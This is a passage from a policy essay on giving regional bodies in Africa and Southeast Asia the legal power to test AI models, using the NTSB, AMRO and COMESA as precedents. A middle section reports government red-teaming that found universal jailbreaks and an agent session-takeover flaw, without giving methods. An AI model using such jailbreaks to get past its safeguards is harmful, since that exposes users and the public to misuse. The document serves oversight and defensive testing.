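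The board publishes its findings and recommends changes. If it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. This duty places little burden on a government, but it makes ignoring a recommendation more embarrassing, because after the next crash anyone can look up who rejected the advice and why.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have accepted roughly four out of five. This seems to support Majone, because the board won that acceptance through expertise and reputation. But the acceptance rate gives a new checklist for pilots the same weight as a system that costs billions of dollars.

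The board's campaign for automatic train control is a better test. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, it recommended systems that stop a train when the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Railways resisted because of the cost. Congress required the technology on many main lines only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020. The board counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the technology could have prevented, in which about 300 people died.

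For almost forty years, the NTSB had the evidence, the reputation and the freedom to publish, but could not get the railways to make an expensive change. Its investigations still helped, because they gave Congress a ready-made solution when the politics changed. But an AI evaluator would fail at much of its purpose if nobody acted on its findings until after a disaster.

The NTSB is also a generous comparison for a regional AI evaluator, because the NTSB can compel evidence. If airlines could choose which flight recorders to hand over, the NTSB's findings would be less complete and its reputation probably weaker.

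### The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office

ASEAN's members already share a technical office that studies sensitive subjects and has no power over anyone. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), whose members also include China, Japan and South Korea (the "+3"), opened in Singapore in 2011 and became an international organisation in 2016. Its economists monitor the members' economies, warn of risks and recommend policies.

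The office also supports the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation, a $240 billion arrangement that lets members borrow dollars from one another in a crisis. AMRO's opinion could matter a great deal if a government asked for a loan, because its analysis would help the other members decide whether to lend and on what conditions.

But no member borrowed from the arrangement between 2010, when it took effect, and 2025. Members have also limited their reliance on AMRO's judgement. Since 2021, a country has been able to borrow up to 40% of its maximum without an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, up from 30%. Above that share, members rely on the IMF to impose conditions.

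In an ordinary year, therefore, a finance ministry that ignores AMRO's advice loses nothing immediately. Some ministries may follow the advice anyway because they find it convincing, but outsiders can't easily check this. AMRO kept much of its work confidential in its early years and published more of it later. Confidentiality can make governments more candid with their advisers, but it prevents investors and voters from reacting to a warning.

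AMRO shows that governments in the region will pay for a permanent staff of experts and let them examine uncomfortable subjects, which is encouraging for the ASEAN AI Safety Network. But it provides much less evidence that governments will let those experts' findings constrain anyone. AMRO also studies its own member governments, whereas most of the developers the Network would need to test are outside the region.

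### How AI developers have responded

AI developers have made changes after voluntary government tests, mostly to their safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that US government testers had found a way to take over the computer session of one of its agents and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The company also said that more than a dozen reports from the UK's AI Security Institute had led it to improve its protections against biological misuse.

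Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's refusals on many requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with that type of attack instead of just patching the one jailbreak.

These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive, but they are specific enough to be credible. They also fit the managerial view well. The developers did not know about the weaknesses, wanted to fix them and could do so quickly. None of the fixes seems to have made a company give up an important launch.

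In December 2025 the UK institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Finding one took about ten minutes on one model, but more than seven hours on another released six months later. This suggests that developers had made their models harder to misuse, though probably for several reasons besides the institute's work. They still released models with safeguards that a skilled attacker could get past.

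Public cases in which a voluntary test alone led a developer to cancel or postpone a release are hard to find. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public in April 2026, but that was the company's own decision. The clearest delay that year, the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed a binding US order. Private cases may exist, since neither developers nor evaluators have much reason to announce that a test went badly.

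In other cases, testing came too late to affect the release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 before giving it to the UK institute. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. Google disputed the accusation and faced no legal penalty.

Published findings seem to have had even less effect on developers that did not invite the tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights despite the British and American warning about its hacking ability. After CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was better at writing attacks and still had weak safeguards. There is little sign that the warnings changed the developers' release plans, though the developers may have made improvements that these tests did not measure.

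### What makes a finding costly to ignore

The evaluator's influence over an expensive decision depends on what the developer expects to lose. Suppose that postponing a launch would cost a developer C, that ignoring a bad result would cost it L if buyers or regulators reacted, and that the probability of such a reaction is p. If the developer cares only about money, it will postpone when

C < p × L

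For example, if a month's delay costs $40 million and the developer has $100 million of government contracts in the region, a one-in-four chance of losing them is an expected loss of only $25 million, so the developer will launch on time. If the governments have already committed to suspending the contracts after a bad result, p is close to one and the developer will probably wait, even if the evaluator's report is identical.

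It therefore matters that buyers and regulators commit to a response before they know the result. The Global Fund commits to its quality requirements in advance rather than reconsidering them after each inspection. If a health ministry decided the consequences of failing a test only after a popular chatbot had failed, the supplier would have time to lobby it, and hospitals might already depend on the product.

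Buyers can react only to findings that reach them, so the evaluator needs the freedom to publish. If an agreement lets the developer veto publication, an evaluation can still lead to cheap fixes, as long as the evaluator can tell the company's engineers what it found. But the veto makes p close to zero for everything else. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. For AI models, which spread quickly, an evaluator might need a shorter deadline, and could immediately publish a general warning without the technical details.

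The developer also needs to have something to lose in the region. Microsoft sells to governments across Africa and Southeast Asia, and would probably take a threat to those contracts seriously. A developer that publishes its weights for free may have no customers there. In that case L is close to zero, and the evaluator's findings will be more useful to the hospitals, banks and ministries that are deciding whether to run the model.

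## How could a regional body outside the EU gain these powers?

Some African organisations already have binding power over companies, although none was given it to regulate AI. The most useful example for an AI evaluator is the competition authority of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 countries that includes Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya. The authority can demand documents, stop a merger and ban a dangerous product.

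### How COMESA's authority gets its powers

COMESA's founding treaty lets its Council of Ministers make regulations that are binding in full on every member state, and Article 55 names competition as a subject for such regulations. The ministers used both provisions to approve new competition and consumer protection regulations on 4 December 2025 (COMESA, 2025). The regulations took effect the next day and replaced a set from 2004, according to Clyde & Co's *A New Era for Regional Merger Control* (2026).

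This is a firmer legal basis than an African Union regulation would have, because COMESA's members ratified the treaty that provides for binding regulations. But the preamble describes the treaty as making regulations binding on member states, and only Regulation 3 extends this to "undertakings" (businesses). A company could therefore argue that the ministers gave themselves more power than the treaty allows. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, because companies have been filing mergers with the authority since 2013.

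The authority can order anyone to supply information for a merger review if its notice gives the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. In an investigation, it can also summon witnesses, search premises, copy records wherever a company stores them and take product samples. National officials assist with searches and ask a judge for permission where it is needed.

Companies may not complete a large cross-border merger until the authority approves it. The authority should decide within 120 days unless it extends the review. It can attach conditions or prohibit the merger, and can order companies that went ahead anyway to undo it. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

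Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover in the COMESA region, including for obstructing an investigation or giving incomplete or misleading answers. A company that pays late owes another 2% of the fine per day. The AI Act's limit is 3%, but it applies to worldwide turnover. A developer with $10 billion in sales worldwide and $100 million in the COMESA region would risk up to $300 million in the EU and $10 million in COMESA.

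A company can challenge a decision in the COMESA Court of Justice within 45 days, but must obey the decision in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The court has heard a case much like *Van Gend en Loos*. Polytol, a Mauritian paint importer, had paid customs duty on goods from Egypt, and the Mauritian Supreme Court would not enforce the COMESA treaty because Mauritius had not made it part of national law. Polytol went to the COMESA court, which ruled in 2013 that the duty broke the treaty.

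### How governments came to accept it

The 2004 regulations went unenforced for more than eight years. *The COMESA Competition Commission (CCC), Earlier Experiences and Lessons* (Kigwiru and Mwemba, 2021) covers those years and what followed. It is well informed but not neutral, since Mwemba now runs the authority. George Lipimile, the authority's first chief executive, blamed the delay mainly on a lack of money, because governments unfamiliar with the idea were slow to fund it.

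When COMESA began enforcing its competition rules in January 2013, Kenya's competition authority consulted the country's attorney-general and warned COMESA that the rules would not take precedence over Kenyan law, according to Nation's *Authority criticises Comesa arm over rollout of competition rules*. Kenya had not made the treaty or the regulations part of its national law, and its authority kept asking companies to file their mergers in Nairobi as well. Companies complained that COMESA had set no minimum size for the mergers they had to report, and about the filing fee, which Nation put at $500,000.

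COMESA's ministers could have given the regional authority explicit exclusive jurisdiction at that point, but the authority chose not to press for it. Instead, it signed cooperation agreements with national regulators, trained their staff and helped countries without competition laws to write them. It also cut its fees and set minimum sizes for the mergers that companies must report.

Perhaps most importantly, COMESA's regional authority began sharing filing fees with the countries whose regulators had lost them. It now keeps half of each fee and divides the rest among the affected countries in proportion to the companies' turnover there. In 2019 Kenya changed its rules so that companies only had to tell the national authority, within 14 days, that they had filed with COMESA.

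Under the 2025 regulations, a government that still demands its own filing for a merger that COMESA handles loses its share of the fee. The regulations give the regional authority exclusive jurisdiction over large mergers, but in 2026 the Kenyan law firm CM Advocates was still advising clients, in *COMESA Competition and Consumer Protection Regulations 2025*, that both regional and national rules may apply.

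An AI evaluator could copy the fee arrangement by charging developers a fixed sum for each model it tests and passing half to national regulators. Regulators would then gain from sending it their cases. But companies pay merger fees because they cannot complete the deal without paying, and developers would need a similar reason to pay. The law would also have to set the same fee whether a model passes or fails, or the evaluator might hesitate to fail models from the developers that pay it the most.

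### A decided case and an open one

The authority's record is much stronger on mergers than on investigations. It had reviewed more than 480 mergers, but only 50 cases of restrictive business practices and 60 consumer cases, according to Businge's *COMESA watchdog steps up oversight with tougher action on mergers*. Large companies take the duty to report mergers seriously, and the authority has fined some for filing late, including Bosch and Johnson Controls, according to 256 Business News' *COMESA Competition Commission tightens oversight on mergers and consumer protection*.

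Pursuing a company that has not applied for anything is harder, as a dispute over football shows. In 2014 and 2016 the Confederation of African Football (CAF) sold the Qatari broadcaster beIN exclusive rights to its competitions in several COMESA countries. The authority objected that CAF had not held a competitive tender, and that the long contracts and bundled rights shut out other broadcasters. In December 2023 it ordered the two parties to end the 2016 agreement within about a year and fined them $600,000 in total. This was its first fine for a restrictive business practice (Booluck, 2025, *Final Whistle Blown*).

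CAF and beIN appealed. At the hearing in February 2025, they and the authority asked for time to negotiate. The Appeals Board approved their settlement on 28 March, according to the COMESA Competition Commission's *CID Decision on the MOU between Lagardere Sports SAS and beIN Media*. CAF and beIN each paid $300,000 without admitting liability. CAF also kept its commitments on how it will sell future rights, but the existing agreement runs until 2028, four years after the date set in the original order.

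So a regional body in Africa can make a foreign company pay and can influence its later contracts. But the case's reference number includes the year 2017, which suggests that the file was open for about eight years. If an AI evaluator needed that long to settle a dispute over access, the model would be obsolete by the time it was tested.

COMESA's authority is now also investigating an AI market. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar providers of general-purpose AI services from the WhatsApp interface for businesses, while its own assistant stayed. The authority announced an investigation on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission announced investigation into Meta Platforms*. The authority was acting on a complaint from AdLegal, a Ugandan advocacy group.

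The European Commission (2026) opened its own case in December 2025 and ordered Meta to restore rivals' access about six months later, while its investigation continued. COMESA's authority can also issue interim orders, but *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta* (Natoolo) reported in June that the authority had not said when its investigation would end or what penalty Meta might face.

### Could COMESA already ban an unsafe AI model?

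COMESA may be able to ban or recall an AI model if the model comes as a consumer product. Its definition of a product includes services, and Regulation 62 forbids supplying digital content that causes or may cause harm to consumers. Under Regulation 66, the COMESA authority can impose an interim ban on a product for 90 days if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in "impending danger". It can extend the ban, make it permanent or recall the product.

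These provisions come close to a power to block an AI chatbot in 21 countries. An evaluator with no legal power could use them, because anyone may ask the authority to investigate an unfair trade practice. If the evaluator found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Amharic, it could file a complaint, as AdLegal did, and attach its test results. The authority may also bring in outside experts when it decides a case, and these could include the evaluator's staff.

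The authority does not appear to have used these powers against an AI model, and a developer would have a good argument against them. The treaty article that the regulations cite is about competition and free trade, so a ban unrelated to either might fail for the same reason as the EU's tobacco advertising directive.

Access to the model would be even less certain. The authority can demand documents and take samples of products, but the regulations do not mention model weights or versions without safeguards. It would probably be able to get a developer's test reports but have much more trouble getting the model.

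### OHADA and the West African monetary union

Seventeen mostly French-speaking African countries share business laws through the Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa (OHADA), created by a 1993 treaty. Its Council of Ministers adopts "uniform acts" on subjects such as company law and insolvency, which apply directly in every member state and override conflicting national law. Each act needs a unanimous vote of the states present and voting, so a single government can block it.

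A common court in Abidjan hears final appeals from all seventeen countries on the uniform acts. Governments accepted this partly because they wanted to attract investors, who disliked business laws that were old, hard to find and different in each country. Most members had also inherited French law, so their lawyers already worked with similar concepts.

OHADA has no agency that supervises companies, and national courts apply its law in everyday cases. Some national supreme courts were reluctant to give up appeals to OHADA's court in Abidjan. The uniform acts can define a crime but leave each state to set the punishment, and several states took years to do so. If an AI evaluator relied on similar rules, refusing it access could be illegal in all seventeen member states but punishable in only, say, six.

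The West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU) has eight members, which share the CFA franc. Its regulations apply directly in member states, and its Council of Ministers can adopt them by a two-thirds majority. The shared currency helps explain why governments gave up so much control, since a reckless bank in one member state can endanger the money of the other seven. A Banking Commission supervises banks in all eight and can stop a bank from operating by withdrawing its licence.

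WAEMU has enforced its competition law less effectively. Its Commission took over the power to decide cases and left national authorities mainly to investigate. But the Commission had too few staff to replace them, and it has decided few cases. A regional AI evaluator could make the same mistake by taking over testing from national institutes before it has enough engineers.

In all three organisations, governments delegated power over a narrow subject where they expected a benefit, such as fee income, investment or a stable currency. Each organisation also has a court. AI testing offers governments a less obvious benefit, and they would have to create most of the institutions for it.

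### Five routes for an AI evaluator

The estimates below assume that the governments involved support the plan and have found the money. They are rough, and delays are more likely than early finishes.

| Route | Likely time | Who it leaves out | What a developer risks by refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | 6 to 10 years | States that do not ratify or domesticate it | A regional fine or ban |
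| African Union regulation | 1 to 2 years to adopt, longer to implement | In practice, states that do not implement it | Whatever national law provides |
| Agreement among willing members | 3 to 5 years | Every state outside the group | A fine or ban within the group |
| National laws that name the evaluator | 1 to 3 years for the first states | States without such a law | A national fine or suspension |
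| Procurement terms | 3 to 12 months | Private users, and models that governments do not buy | Loss of the contract |

One way is a new treaty, which governments would have to negotiate, adopt, sign and ratify. Many would then need to pass a national law, as Kenya is doing for the competition rules of the African free trade area, according to Kajilwa's *New continental competition rules set for December*. The treaty should state that the evaluator's orders bind companies, because COMESA apparently doesn't state this about its own orders, which lets companies argue that they aren't bound. It should also set the maximum fine and name the court that hears appeals.

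The African Medicines Agency opened more than six years after the African Union adopted the agency's treaty, and the Malabo Convention took even longer to enter into force. AI rules negotiated this slowly could be out of date before they apply. A short treaty that leaves technical detail to later regulations would avoid this, because the regulations could be updated without a new treaty. COMESA's ministers, for example, rewrote all their competition rules in 2025 under the existing treaty. The region would still be without powers for most of a decade while it waited for the treaty to take effect.

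The treaty would also have to divide cases between the continental evaluator and smaller blocs. The free trade area's planned competition body will take only cases that involve more than one regional economic community, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That test would not divide AI cases well, since developers usually release a model across the whole continent at once.

One route is a binding African Union regulation, which the AU Commission would draft, ministers would review and the Assembly would adopt. Such a regulation binds states, not companies, so each government would then have to impose the duty on developers.

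Critics could object that no company would have to obey an AU regulation and no government would expect to be punished for ignoring it. Supporters could reply that a regulation can still give every parliament the same access clause and deadline, and that a minister in Lusaka or Dakar can more easily defend a law that the whole continent has agreed on. These are reasons to adopt a regulation alongside national laws, but weak reasons to adopt one alone.

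ASEAN has no comparable form of decision. Smaller African blocs with binding regulations, such as COMESA, might gain these powers more easily than the AU if their treaties cover the subject.

**An agreement among willing members.** Three or four governments could sign their own treaty and let others join later. They would still have to ratify it and pass any national laws it needed, but they could let it take effect after only a few ratifications, without waiting for reluctant neighbours. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam could do this outside ASEAN's structures without the consent of the other eight members.

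Five of the European Community's ten members did something similar in 1985, when they agreed at Schengen, in Luxembourg, to remove the checks at their shared borders. The checks did not end until 1995, which shows that small groups are not always fast. The agreement became part of EU law in 1999.

A small group of countries may have too small a market to influence a large developer, which could stop selling there. The risk depends on which countries join. An ambitious AI company would find it difficult to give up Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Egypt, but not four small economies. The group could gain influence by publishing its results, because a developer that left to avoid a test would then raise suspicion in the countries where it stayed.

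A national parliament could pass a law that lets its regulator appoint the regional body's staff as inspectors and order developers to give them access to models. The law would need to list the kinds of access the regulator can order, including access to weights and to versions without safeguards. It would also need to set a fine for refusal and allow the regulator to share confidential results with the regional body. National courts would apply it like any other national law, and no treaty would have to be incorporated into domestic law first.

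A national AI law can take effect quickly. Vietnam's did so less than three months after parliament passed it, though its access powers are probably too weak for this purpose. The regulator would also keep the final decision, which should make the arrangement easier to accept for governments that are reluctant to give each other orders.

However, ten parliaments would probably write somewhat different laws, and a developer could challenge an order in each country's courts. A model law with a common access clause would reduce the differences, though the slow adoption of the AU's model law on medicines suggests it might not spread far. But differences matter less for access than for most regulation, because one valid order is enough to get the AI model tested, and the findings are useful everywhere.

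A government that buys AI can make access for testing a condition of the sale. Its procurement office would write a standard clause and include it in both the tender and the signed contract. The clause should name the evaluator, cover each new version of the model, stop the developer from reading the evaluator's prompts, and protect the evaluator's right to publish. It should also let the government suspend payment if the developer refuses access.

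The contract has to bind the company that controls the model. Many ministries buy AI through a local reseller or a cloud company, and a reseller that doesn't have the model's weights cannot provide them. The clause should therefore require the reseller to get the developer's written consent before the government signs.

Developers might refuse the clause, and a ministry that badly needs the product and is buying alone would probably then drop it. Several governments that used the same clause and bought together could hold out for longer, especially if they invited more than one developer to bid. This route takes only months and needs no new legislation in most countries, so a regional body could start with it and use the experience to draft the national laws.

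### A hypothetical refusal

In a hypothetical region of ten states, A to J, the first three have national laws that let their regulators inspect AI models and appoint the regional evaluator to do it. A foreign developer's chatbot has sales of $200 million a year across the region, including $80 million from A, $30 million from B and $10 million from C. The evaluator hears that the chatbot's safeguards fail in local languages and asks for a version without the safeguards. The developer refuses because it estimates that the risk of a leak, the staff time and the delay to its next launch would cost it $150 million.

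If the region has only a network that issues guidance, that network can do little more than test the public version, publish the developer's refusal and warn the ten governments. The developer has broken no law and keeps its $200 million, unless some of its customers object.

Now suppose the three national laws support the network. A's regulator orders the developer to open the model within 20 days and appoints the network's staff as inspectors. The developer refuses again and asks a court in A to suspend the order. If the court declines, the regulator can fine the developer and suspend the chatbot, and B and C can do the same. With fines of 10% of national turnover, the developer would owe $12 million and lose $120 million in sales in the first year.

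That $132 million is less than the $150 million the developer expects access to cost, so the developer leaves A, B and C and keeps selling in the other seven states. Nobody tests the version without safeguards. The three laws have protected users in A, B and C from an untested chatbot, but D to J have gained only a warning.

If the developer had put its cost at $50 million, A's law would have been enough to secure access. Refusing would have cost more, with a fine of $8 million and $80 million in lost sales, so the developer would have opened the model. The network would then have run one test, and all ten states could have learned from it as far as A's confidentiality rules allowed. One state's power to compel access can therefore help the whole region. If the test had gone badly, though, only A, B and C could have suspended the chatbot under these laws, each within its own borders.

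Under a full treaty that all ten states have ratified and put into effect, the evaluator sends one order and a common court hears the challenge. A fine of 10% of regional turnover would be $20 million, and a ban would cost the developer $200 million in annual sales. Together, that is $220 million, which exceeds $150 million, so the developer opens the model. If the evaluator finds a serious danger, the treaty also lets it stop sales in all ten states at once.

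These sums exaggerate the pressure on the developer because they assume it has no doubt that the authorities will act, and they count lost sales rather than lost profits. They also leave out timing. A could have its law in two years, whereas a treaty negotiated from 2027 might not produce its first order until the mid-2030s.

### What no route solves

All five routes work only if the developer has something to lose in the region. A company with no office, bank account or paying customers there can ignore a fine, because courts in other countries generally will not collect a foreign government's penalties. COMESA treats an unpaid fine as a debt and can sue for it in the COMESA court, but even if it wins, it can collect only if the company has assets to collect from. A regulator could instead put pressure on local resellers, payment companies and internet providers, which might stop a subscription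 service but wouldn't give the evaluator access to the model.

A developer's home state can also forbid what a regional body orders. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, even a treaty among all 55 African Union members would not have let their evaluators keep testing. Governments could seek a trade agreement in which the US promises continued access for safety testing, but such agreements usually contain exceptions for national security, the most likely grounds for a block.

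Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no treaty, law or contract can get the copies back. A government can tell hospitals and banks not to use the model and order hosting companies in its territory to remove it. These measures will not stop someone who runs the model on their own computer to write malware, so the evaluator can do more good by warning the people likely to be attacked.
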